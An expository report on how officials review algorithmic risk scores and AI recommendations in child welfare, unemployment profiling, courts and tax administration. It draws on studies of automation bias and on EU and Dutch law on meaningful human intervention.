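When someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. The worker has the caller's account and can also look up hundreds of items of administrative data, including earlier welfare cases and criminal records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses these data into one score:

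1. For each child, one model estimates the probability that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Another estimates the probability of a further report to the hotline.
2. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20.
3. The worker sees only the highest of these scores.
4. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the software adds a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the call.

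The scores were faulty because some of the database queries that supplied the models wrongly returned zero. A family with several earlier reports could therefore be scored as if it had none. Some scores also differed because the records changed between the call and the recalculation, for example when staff identified a different adult as the perpetrator.

The errors were mostly small but very common. A fuller 2022 analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also with the main title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, covers 10,946 referrals in which the worker had a choice. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent, too high in 24 percent and correct in only 22 percent. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a flag, 1,958 (69 percent) did not. Only 41 referrals had a flag by mistake.

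### Decisions on wrong scores

Families with similar displayed scores had different chances of an investigation, so workers were not simply following the screen. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, but only about 30 percent of the others. Scores that were too high made less difference, except at the top of the scale, where workers were more likely to dismiss the call if the true score was lower.

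Workers also rejected flags fairly often, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. They dismissed 34 percent of all flagged referrals and 43 percent of those with a false flag. The gap is weak evidence that they could partly tell false flags from correct ones. If the second figure is based on about 41 referrals, the number in the later analysis, chance alone could move it by 15 percentage points either way.

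Later events suggest that many of the corrections were sound. After an investigation, the county may accept a family for services, which means offering help to reduce the risk. In the 11 to 15 range, it accepted more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and 15 percent of the others. The county has no such outcome for the calls that workers dismissed, and fraud records have the same gap.

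A worker could correct a wrong score without noticing it was wrong. Someone who ignored the score and judged only from the call and the records would investigate a high-risk family just as readily whether the screen displayed 19 or 7, and she would appear in the statistics to be correcting errors. But call workers as a group did not ignore the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 77 percent of referrals whose recalculated score called for a flag, up from 65 percent, and 49 percent of the rest, down from 61 percent. Fogliato and colleagues found no similar shift between two earlier periods, so the tool probably caused the change.

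### The regression analysis of 2022

Workers differ in how readily they investigate, and some allegations are more serious than others. Fogliato and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of an investigation with the others held constant. They accounted for the month, the worker, the type of allegation and the recalculated score.

The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for referrals with too low a score as for correctly scored referrals. A low score can hardly have made workers more eager to investigate. The likelier explanation is that the fault affected riskier families more, perhaps because they had more past records that could go missing from the score. Among investigated families, the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high for those with too low a score as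 for those scored correctly.

The result for flags was less favourable, as families with a false flag had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated compared with similar families without one. Their investigations also seemed less likely to lead to services. This suggests a slight automation bias, possibly because workers had to go to a supervisor to dismiss a flagged call. With 41 cases, the result did not meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance. It is also compatible with the earlier finding, since workers may have trusted false flags less than correct ones and still have investigated some families only because of the flag.

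A missing flag seems to have done little harm, since workers investigated high-risk families at about the same rate with or without it. Most of these families still had fairly high displayed scores, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may also have made workers pay more attention to a family's history.

They also compared investigation rates by race and neighbourhood with the rates that would have resulted if the county had automatically investigated the referrals with the highest displayed scores.

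| Share of referrals investigated | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Displayed score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Difference | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| Difference | 5 points | 1 point | 11 points |

Workers with the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the score alone would have, because they also considered other things, but the tool did not reduce the gap that already existed. The researchers found no sign that workers followed the score more closely for one group than for another. The last column uses the faulty scores, so a correctly working tool might have produced different gaps. A smaller gap also doesn't show that workers chose the right families.

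### Why the workers could compensate

The fault damaged the inputs to the score but left the original records intact. Workers who opened the file could see the earlier reports that the calculation had missed, and they had also heard the call, which the models never used. They therefore had independent information with which to review the output. Many had also made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both advantages probably contributed to the result, but could not test them separately. They leave open whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

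The tool displayed no reasons for its scores. If it had listed its inputs, a worker might have noticed the fault when she saw "no earlier reports" beside a file full of them. But she might instead have relied on the list and decided she didn't need to open the file. Workers compensated for faulty scores in individual cases, which protected some families, but the queries kept returning zeros and the data stayed wrong.

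The study has other limits. It covers one county, and only about 10 percent of scores were off by more than five points, so it provides little evidence of how workers would treat much larger errors. The fault did not affect scores at random, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce it. Most importantly, the recalculated score is only what the model would have predicted from better data. It leaves out the call and cannot establish whether an investigation was the right decision. An investigation may also have added information to a family's file that raised the recalculated score, which would make the worker's decision look better than it was. The researchers expected such changes to affect scores less than the faulty queries did.

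### How caseworkers talk about a score

The Allegheny data contain decisions but not the reasoning behind them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines how caseworkers reason in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decide together whether to investigate a report. The county filmed team meetings as part of a randomised trial in which only some teams could see a score, and the researchers analysed transcripts covering 207 reports.

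The score, again from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The risk was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and reached 35 percent at 20. Teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a provisional decision before they looked up the score. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report.

Caseworkers paid little attention to scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. They had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score did not favour either choice. The screen displayed the predicted removal rate for each score, which they could have used to set a threshold, but they discussed only the score.

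Caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, mainly as confirmation. If the score matched their provisional decision, they accepted it without question. If it did not, they usually argued that the software was wrong because it gave too much weight to old events or to factors such as a parent's drinking, or because it lacked context. In one case they dismissed a report despite a score of 19, because the earlier concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.

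Some of the caseworkers' explanations for surprising scores were well founded. The software did not use the new report, so it could not account for a fresh injury or a recent divorce. But caseworkers also sometimes mistakenly attributed a score to a parent's criminal record, which the software did not use. A plausible explanation for a surprising score can keep a team from checking whether it has missed something itself.

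Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse, saw a score of 16 and reconsidered an ambiguous injury. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert the colleagues who were already investigating the family. Both changes led to more scrutiny. Across the reports, they found no significant association between the score and the decision.

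A faulty score would probably not have misled these teams easily, but a correct score would rarely have helped them notice their own mistakes. The transcripts come from the tool's early months in one county, when caseworkers had received three hours of training and knew that researchers would watch the recordings. Nobody introduced or identified wrong scores, so the transcripts show how caseworkers handled disagreement but not how often they were right.

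### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Polish job centres seem to be the opposite case. From 2014 to 2019 they used a rule-based program to sort unemployed people into three categories called profiles (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*). The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which excluded them from the regular programmes and in practice usually left them with no help.

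The program scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, education and length of unemployment, came from existing records. A counsellor entered the others during an interview and could then change the resulting profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 percent of cases. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had done so at least once, so many knew about the option and were willing to use it.

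To change a profile, the counsellor had to type a justification, and the software warned her that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected such conditions, which she groups under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

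Counsellors could also influence the result by choosing which answers to enter, and the unemployed person could not see the options. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, and one counsellor described ticking "too much competition" when a person's main problem was having no address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), some clerks treated the computer's result as final, some used it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the person wanted.

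Caseworkers who adjust a person's answers change the profile without the change appearing as an override. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly, and that they worked around it invisibly. These workarounds could help or harm the person. They also put false data into the system, so anyone who later studied the records would see competition listed as the obstacle for people who were in fact homeless.

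Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the country's system for profiling unemployed people ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in a government evaluation 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. The system ended because of its legal basis, however. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the tool could use. *Profiling help for an unemployed person* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports that profiling had become a routine procedure and that it ended in June 2019.

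### What an override rate can measure

An override rate depends on how often the software is wrong as well as how carefully officials review its recommendations, so a rate of 0.58 percent does not by itself prove careless review. Suppose officials review 10,000 recommendations and change 58, and each change either corrects a wrong decision or makes a right one wrong.

| Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones changed | Right ones changed | Wrong decisions after review |
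|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 58 | 0 | 1,942 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 58 | 2,058 |

The override rate is the same in all three rows, although the officials are perfect in the first and do only harm in the last. A high override rate is no more informative, because officials who rejected half of the recommendations by tossing a coin would correct about 1,000 of the 2,000 wrong ones and overturn about 4,000 of the 8,000 right ones.

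In Poland, the working conditions make the first row unlikely. Five-minute interviews, ambiguous questions and missing answer options must have produced more than a handful of wrong profiles, though the rate alone could not have shown this. Overrides also did not always protect the unemployed person. Training material told counsellors that they could change a profile if someone's attitude did not seem to match his answers.

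A more useful measure compares how often officials override wrong recommendations with how often they override right ones. Good reviewers change many wrong recommendations and few right ones. Researchers could attempt this comparison in Allegheny County because they had a second set of scores. An agency without a second set would need to check random cases by hand, including some in which the official agreed with the software.

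Agencies could also follow the Douglas County procedure and have officials record a provisional decision before they see the score. This would distinguish officials whose decision already matched the score from those who changed their decision to match it. In a log of final decisions alone, both would look like agreement.

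## Experiments on officials who review automated recommendations

Call workers in Allegheny County compensated for many faulty risk scores, but the fault did not affect families at random, and nobody knew for certain which decisions were right. Experimenters can avoid both problems by choosing at random who receives a recommendation, and by using cases with known answers or following what happens to people afterwards.

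Most experimenters give the recommendation to some reviewers and withhold it from others, which measures how the software affects officials' performance. An agency that has officials review automated decisions needs to know how much their review improves those decisions. Measuring this requires scoring the software on its own as well, which few experimenters have done.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

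*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. The researchers randomly varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, and counted it as automation bias if participants followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the later studies they also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more when it matches a stereotype.

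| Study | Participants | Automation bias | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No evidence | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No evidence | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No evidence | No evidence |

In the second study, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This was equally true whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm, so the software was not the cause.

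The researchers ran the third study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They suggest the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, such as training. Training is one possible reason for a similar gap in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which found people at the United States Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public.

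The Dutch test of automation bias examined only whether participants followed bad advice more often when it came from an algorithm than from another source. It found no evidence that they did, but they may still have been poor at rejecting bad advice, because following it equally often from both sources would have given the same result. They were also judging hypothetical teachers, with no other cases waiting and no consequences for anyone.

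### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals handle a model that is biased as a whole. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or banking. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had picked did well.

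The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

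Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, professionals still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians, despite the warning. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

Participants did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice shifted their choices, but personal preferences had about the same influence in all three groups. Participants who preferred men chose more men with or without a model.

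The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is true when the comparison is with professionals who decided alone, because the generic model introduced a bias against women that they did not have. But the professionals who received the model's advice were probably less biased than the model would have been alone, because they departed from its advice so often.

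The experiment also gave participants no way to discover that a particular recommendation was wrong. They saw only the six applicant characteristics that the model used, and could not check a file or telephone an employer. A benefits officer usually has more information, but also more cases and less time. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described conditions that do resemble those in an office. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct.

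### A child protection trial that measured harm

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied real child welfare decisions and what happened to the children afterwards. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. As in Douglas County, a new tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home, without using the new allegation. It drew mainly on records of the family's past contact with child welfare services, which workers could already look up.

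For 17 months from November 2020, the trial randomly assigned each household to one of two groups, and the team could see the score for only one group. A family that was reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

The researchers then followed the children's hospital visits across the state. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including those for injuries and drug exposure, into a harm index.

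| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (in standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −0.03 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1 percent of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, the result for the index is only just significant and the result for injuries is not. The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, and they had not planned the analysis of the worst 1 percent. Other ways of combining the visits gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.100. All six kinds of visit became less frequent, which makes a real benefit likely, but its size is uncertain.

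Teams with the score chose better among families with similar scores, investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. Their choices improved mostly in complex reports. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of reconstructing a family's history, so they could pay more attention to recent changes.

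The score may also have prevented some unnecessary investigations. When teams did not see it, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar score, but the rates were comparable when they did see it. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

No group of families had decisions made by software alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, but the estimate depends on assumptions about families whom nobody investigated.

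Of the experiments described here, the Douglas County trial is the closest to ordinary office work, because the workers decided real cases under normal time pressure. But the score worked as intended, so the trial cannot show whether the teams would have noticed a faulty one. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes, partly because of the pandemic and partly because families who were reported again could switch groups.

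### Recommendations and drafts from language models

Courts in the United States can issue a default judgment, a ruling for the party that sued, when the other side does not respond. In Los Angeles, only 6 percent of people sued over debts respond, so the court's own check is often the only one. Staff have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 92 randomly chosen requests, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects that should have prevented a judgment.

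The researchers built an assistant that uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to judge whether a case meets each requirement. It displays the passage or table from the court file that it relied on. To test it, they recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the students, chosen at random, had the assistant. Three trained annotators had already reviewed every case independently, and the researchers took the majority answer as correct.

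Students without the assistant judged about 88 percent of the requirements correctly. Those with it judged about 94 percent correctly and took 26 percent less time. The assistant alone was right about 93 percent of the time, roughly one percentage point less than the students who used it, and this difference was not statistically significant.

The published rates can be used to work out where the improvement came from. The table covers the five requirements that some cases failed, with 204 reviews in each group. A "wrong objection" means rejecting something that was in order.

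| Requirement | Defects | Found without assistant | Found with assistant | Wrong objections without | Wrong objections with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
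| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 128 | 70 |

The students made 66 fewer errors with the assistant. They raised 58 fewer wrong objections but found only eight more defects, six of them for one requirement. The assistant therefore mainly helped students confirm that a case was in order. This saves time and spares creditors unjustified delays, but it does less for a debtor whose case contains a defect.

Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some that students without it avoided. Some automation bias therefore remained, although it lowered accuracy less than the assistant's correct advice raised it.

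Court staff have more experience than law students but less time, and they normally have no checklist. With four minutes per case, they might benefit more from the assistant than the students did, or they might accept its answers without reading the cited passages.

Experienced officials in Colorado gained less from a language model. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with eight officials who decide unemployment claims. When the claimant and the employer disagree, the official sends them follow-up questions. A small model that the researchers had trained on the state's past claims suggested topics and drafted the questions, and the official edited them. Editing the questions is closer to checking inputs than to reviewing outputs, because the answers become the data for the decision.

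Each official worked with and without the model in alternating weeks, with the starting condition chosen at random. They produced 788 sets of questions for 200 old claims. Six senior colleagues compared the sets without knowing who or what had written them, and found no significant difference in quality between questions written with and without the model. The average time differed by four seconds. Officials asked slightly more questions with the model, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8.

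All eight officials nevertheless called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. The two who said it often helped them find new topics did write better questions with it, according to the reviewers. That could mean the tool helps weaker officials catch up, but two people are too few to be sure. The researchers chose Llama 3 8B because they needed a model that could run inside the state's secure system. It is far weaker than current leading models, so a better one might have given a different result.

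Caseworkers at non-profit organisations, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims, have tested a chatbot that answers questions about the rules. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 percent in a randomised trial, with the largest gains in the hardest situations. Chen, Esposito and colleagues found that newer staff benefited most, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a report by the developer and university researchers. The effect depends on the chatbot's accuracy, which Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues examine in *LLMs in social services* (2026). *Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarises a trial of this kind as showing that accurate chatbots can help with factual questions.

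### Aids to better review

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2021 laboratory experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. An agency that chose its software based on staff preference could therefore pick the version that protects claimants least.

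Deciding before seeing the advice may also make good advice less effective. The Douglas County teams that Eiermann and colleagues studied made a provisional decision before they looked up the score, and they seldom changed it afterwards. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams heard the new allegation, looked up the score and then discussed the case, and children fared better. The two counties differ in other ways, so this comparison only suggests that the order matters. An agency could test this by randomising when officials see the score.

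**Showing the source records.** In the default judgment experiment, students who received recommendations could check each one against the cited passage. The other students saw neither, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the passages from that of the recommendations. Worledge and colleagues describe another experiment, by Nielsen and others, that tested two ways of presenting legal complaints to 206 law students. Highlighting relevant text cut their working time by 30 percent without a measured loss of quality, whereas summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

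A cited passage can reveal that the software misread a record, but not that the record itself is wrong.

Explaining why the software reached its result can increase people's reliance on incorrect recommendations, as happened in three studies that Worledge and colleagues cite. They also cite research showing that a model's stated reasons may not match how it reached its answer. Explanations are more helpful when they give people evidence they can use to check the recommendation. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, both models displayed a grade for every characteristic, including gender. Although professionals could see that the generic model marked women down, its advice still shifted their choices against women.

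**More time.** None of these trials varied the time limit alone, but two suggest that it may matter. Without assistance, the law students rejected eight of 11 cases with defects that should have prevented a judgment, while the court had rejected none of the six such cases in its random sample. In Colorado, reviewers compared the questions that officials wrote without the model during the trial with those the agency had originally sent. They preferred the trial questions in 56 percent of comparisons and the originals in 26 percent. Participants in both trials worked without a backlog and knew that researchers would assess their work, and the students had a checklist. It is unclear which of these helped, but better working conditions may improve review at least as much as the software does.

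*Computer Says No* (2021) draws on older research in which people who felt accountable for a decision examined it more thoroughly and used more information, which reduced automation bias. A lighter mental workload also reduced it. The effect of accountability probably depends on which decisions officials have to answer for. Polish job counsellors, for example, had to justify only their changes to a profile, which gave them a reason to agree with the computer. For accountability to cover errors, officials would have to answer for accepting wrong recommendations as well as for mistaken overrides.

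**Planted wrong cases.** An agency can also add recommendations it knows to be wrong to an official's work and count how many she catches. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The trials described here did not test whether planted cases keep officials vigilant. The default judgment experiment does show that such cases are useful for measurement, since the researchers could count missed defects only because they already knew the answers.

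A few planted cases give only a rough measure of how often officials catch errors. If an official catches 14 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 percent. If a team catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60 to 79 percent. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because officials who catch every misspelt name may still miss an income figure that is three years old. The agency would also have to remove each planted case before it affected a real claimant.

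Only some of these aids have evidence that they reduce errors. In the laboratory, people relied less on wrong advice when they made their own decision before seeing it. Recommendations with cited passages made law students more accurate, mostly by preventing wrong objections, but the students' confidence rose by only 2.2 points on a scale of 100, which could be due to chance. Users liked the drafting tool in Colorado, but it did not improve the average result. Satisfaction and confidence are therefore poor measures of whether an aid reduces errors.

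### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from whether reviewers have information that the software does not use. Colorado's social workers had the new allegation, which the score did not include, and they used the score to make better choices without simply following it. The professionals in the European experiment had only the information that the model had already used, so they had no factual basis for overriding it. When they did, they earned no more than those who decided alone.

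The frequency of errors matters too. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of wrong recommendations and mistakenly questions 5 percent of correct ones.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Justified objections | Mistaken objections |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 |

Four out of five of her objections are right in the first row, but only about one in seven is right in the second, although she is just as skilled. If colleagues keep telling her that her objections were unfounded, she may stop raising them. The law students had a similar problem with the chain of ownership, where only six of 204 reviews involved a defect. Without the assistant, they made about 25 objections and were right in three. Experimenters often include many wrong cases so that they have enough to analyse, so their detection rates may be too high for an office where errors are rare. More accurate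 software would make this problem worse, because officials would see even fewer errors.

Overriding the software also took almost no effort in some of these experiments. A law student clicked "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and a bank employee chose between two applicants. In Allegheny County and the Polish job centres, officials had to do extra work to override the software. An official who is only fairly sure that the software is wrong might override it in an experiment but accept its result at work. None of these experiments randomly varied how much effort an override took, so they cannot show how much a required justification discourages corrections.

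Reviewers may also behave differently once they have used a tool for months. The students saw 12 cases in one session, whereas court staff may handle hundreds. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that can measure such changes. In the child protection trial, the reduction in harm was similar for children reported in each of the first three quarters of the period but disappeared for those reported in the last quarter, perhaps because the researchers had less time to observe their hospital visits. According to Digital Government Hub, caseworkers in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles tended to use the benefits chatbot less as the weeks went on.

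## What the law requires of the human part

Whether an official catches a wrong figure depends largely on what she can see, how much time she has and how easily she can disagree with the software. Some recent laws and official guidance address these conditions. Older rules mostly specify whether a person must take part at all, and only some cover the data that person relies on.

### The European ban and its exceptions

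Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this right as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

As an exception, software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Public agencies rely mainly on the third exception, under which a parliament can allow a benefits office to decide claims without an official.

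For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees at least the right to have a person intervene, to state one's view and to contest the decision. It does not list these rights for decisions authorised by law, but the Court held that the authorising law must include them. That law must also require the agency to minimise the risk of errors and correct inaccuracies.

The right to human intervention does not help a Swedish parent who unknowingly confirms an outdated income. Article 5 of the GDPR is more relevant to her case because it requires personal data to be accurate and, "where necessary, kept up to date", whether software or an official makes the decision. The agency must be able to demonstrate that it complies, but Article 5 does not prescribe an input check or set a maximum age for records.

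Article 5 also requires data to be adequate and relevant for their purpose. This could cover correct data that an agency misuses. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, divided annual pay totals evenly across fortnights. The GDPR did not apply there, but a European agency that did the same would have difficulty showing that the totals, though accurate, were adequate for calculating a fortnightly benefit.

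Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in a package of amendments to digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was a draft for negotiations between member states. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a Council compromise that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure.

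### A score as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA ruling, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

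The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court held that producing a score that plays such a decisive part is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 22 by splitting the process in two. The applicant would also be unable to get an explanation, because the bank does not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would have no duty to tell her.

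The same reasoning could apply to a public agency whose officials almost always follow a score. Polish job counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of the profiles that their software produced, so such a profile might count as an automated decision, even though counsellors entered some of the answers used to produce it. The risk scores in Allegheny County would be harder to classify this way, because call workers dismissed about a third of the flagged reports.

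The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes decisive. A low override rate is a good reason for a court to ask how officials reach their decisions, but it does not by itself prove that they simply follow the score.

### When software only chooses whom to check

In 2024 the Dutch government asked its data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether the tax administration needed new legislation for software that selects tax returns for checking. The authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Dutch law allows agencies to automate decisions that are not based on profiling, so the authority first had to define profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

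Its example is a tax office that selects everyone who declares more than a certain amount. The office is profiling these people if it selects them because people above that amount tend to present a risk, but if the law sets a different tax rate above that amount and the office selects them for that reason, it is only applying the law to an established fact. An office that uses profiling to mark 1 percent of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99 percent as low risk.

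Choosing a return for a manual check is a decision based on profiling. But a light, ordinary check that people can expect does not normally affect them significantly, even if it makes errors more likely to be found. Article 22 therefore does not normally prohibit the selection. The effect can become significant if it lasts a long time, carries over into another context or keeps recurring for the same person.

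If the software does not select a return, it can issue the tax assessment without involving an official. The assessment has legal effects, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens regards calculating the amount as a separate decision that does not depend on the profiling. The tax office may therefore automate the calculation, as long as the assessment states that the office used automated risk selection. The two steps are still connected in practice, because if the selection software misses a return with a false figure, the next program calculates the tax from that figure.

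The authority is stricter about later use of the selection. If an agency automatically stores or shares the result for other uses before an official has meaningfully reviewed it, this will readily count as a significant effect and require specific legislation. The rule would limit one kind of feedback loop, in which a suspicion is recorded as a fact in someone's file. It would not correct the imbalance that arises when officials examine only the selected cases, even if they record the results accurately.

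Favourable decisions can also fall under Article 22. The authority reads Dutch rulings about Ola and Uber drivers as showing that a decision can affect someone significantly even if it benefits them. The test is whether decisions of that type could have a major effect on people. Under this reading, the ban can still apply to an agency that automates only approvals.

A year later, the authority doubted whether the tax administration (Belastingdienst) met these conditions. Its letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), drew on the administration's own answers about more than 100 selection tools. For over half of them, the selection criteria rested on general experience or the administration had not documented the reasons. Some tools had no human intervention, and for others the administration did not know whether they had any. The law does not always require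 intervention, for example when a selection has no significant consequences. But an agency that does not know whether officials intervene cannot show that they do so where the law requires it. In its summary of the letter, the Belastingdienst acknowledged that officials did not always intervene meaningfully after a selection, or that it had not yet been able to show that they did.

### Tests of meaningful intervention

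If a person intervenes meaningfully before a decision takes effect, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because the decision is not solely automated. The GDPR does not define "meaningful", so the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, proposed tests in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the final guidance to 23 July 2025. According to the authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the final guidance covers the same four subjects as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance.

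The draft covers input data in more detail than most legal texts. An official should consider everything relevant to the decision, which may include information that the software does not have. She may need to contact the person about an unusual entry, and the authority asks agencies whether she can disregard, supplement or correct the data. For example, a misplaced comma can make an amount look so large that the software treats it as a sign of fraud, or an address field can be empty because the person's address is protected. In both cases, the official has to recognise that the software's interpretation of the record is wrong.

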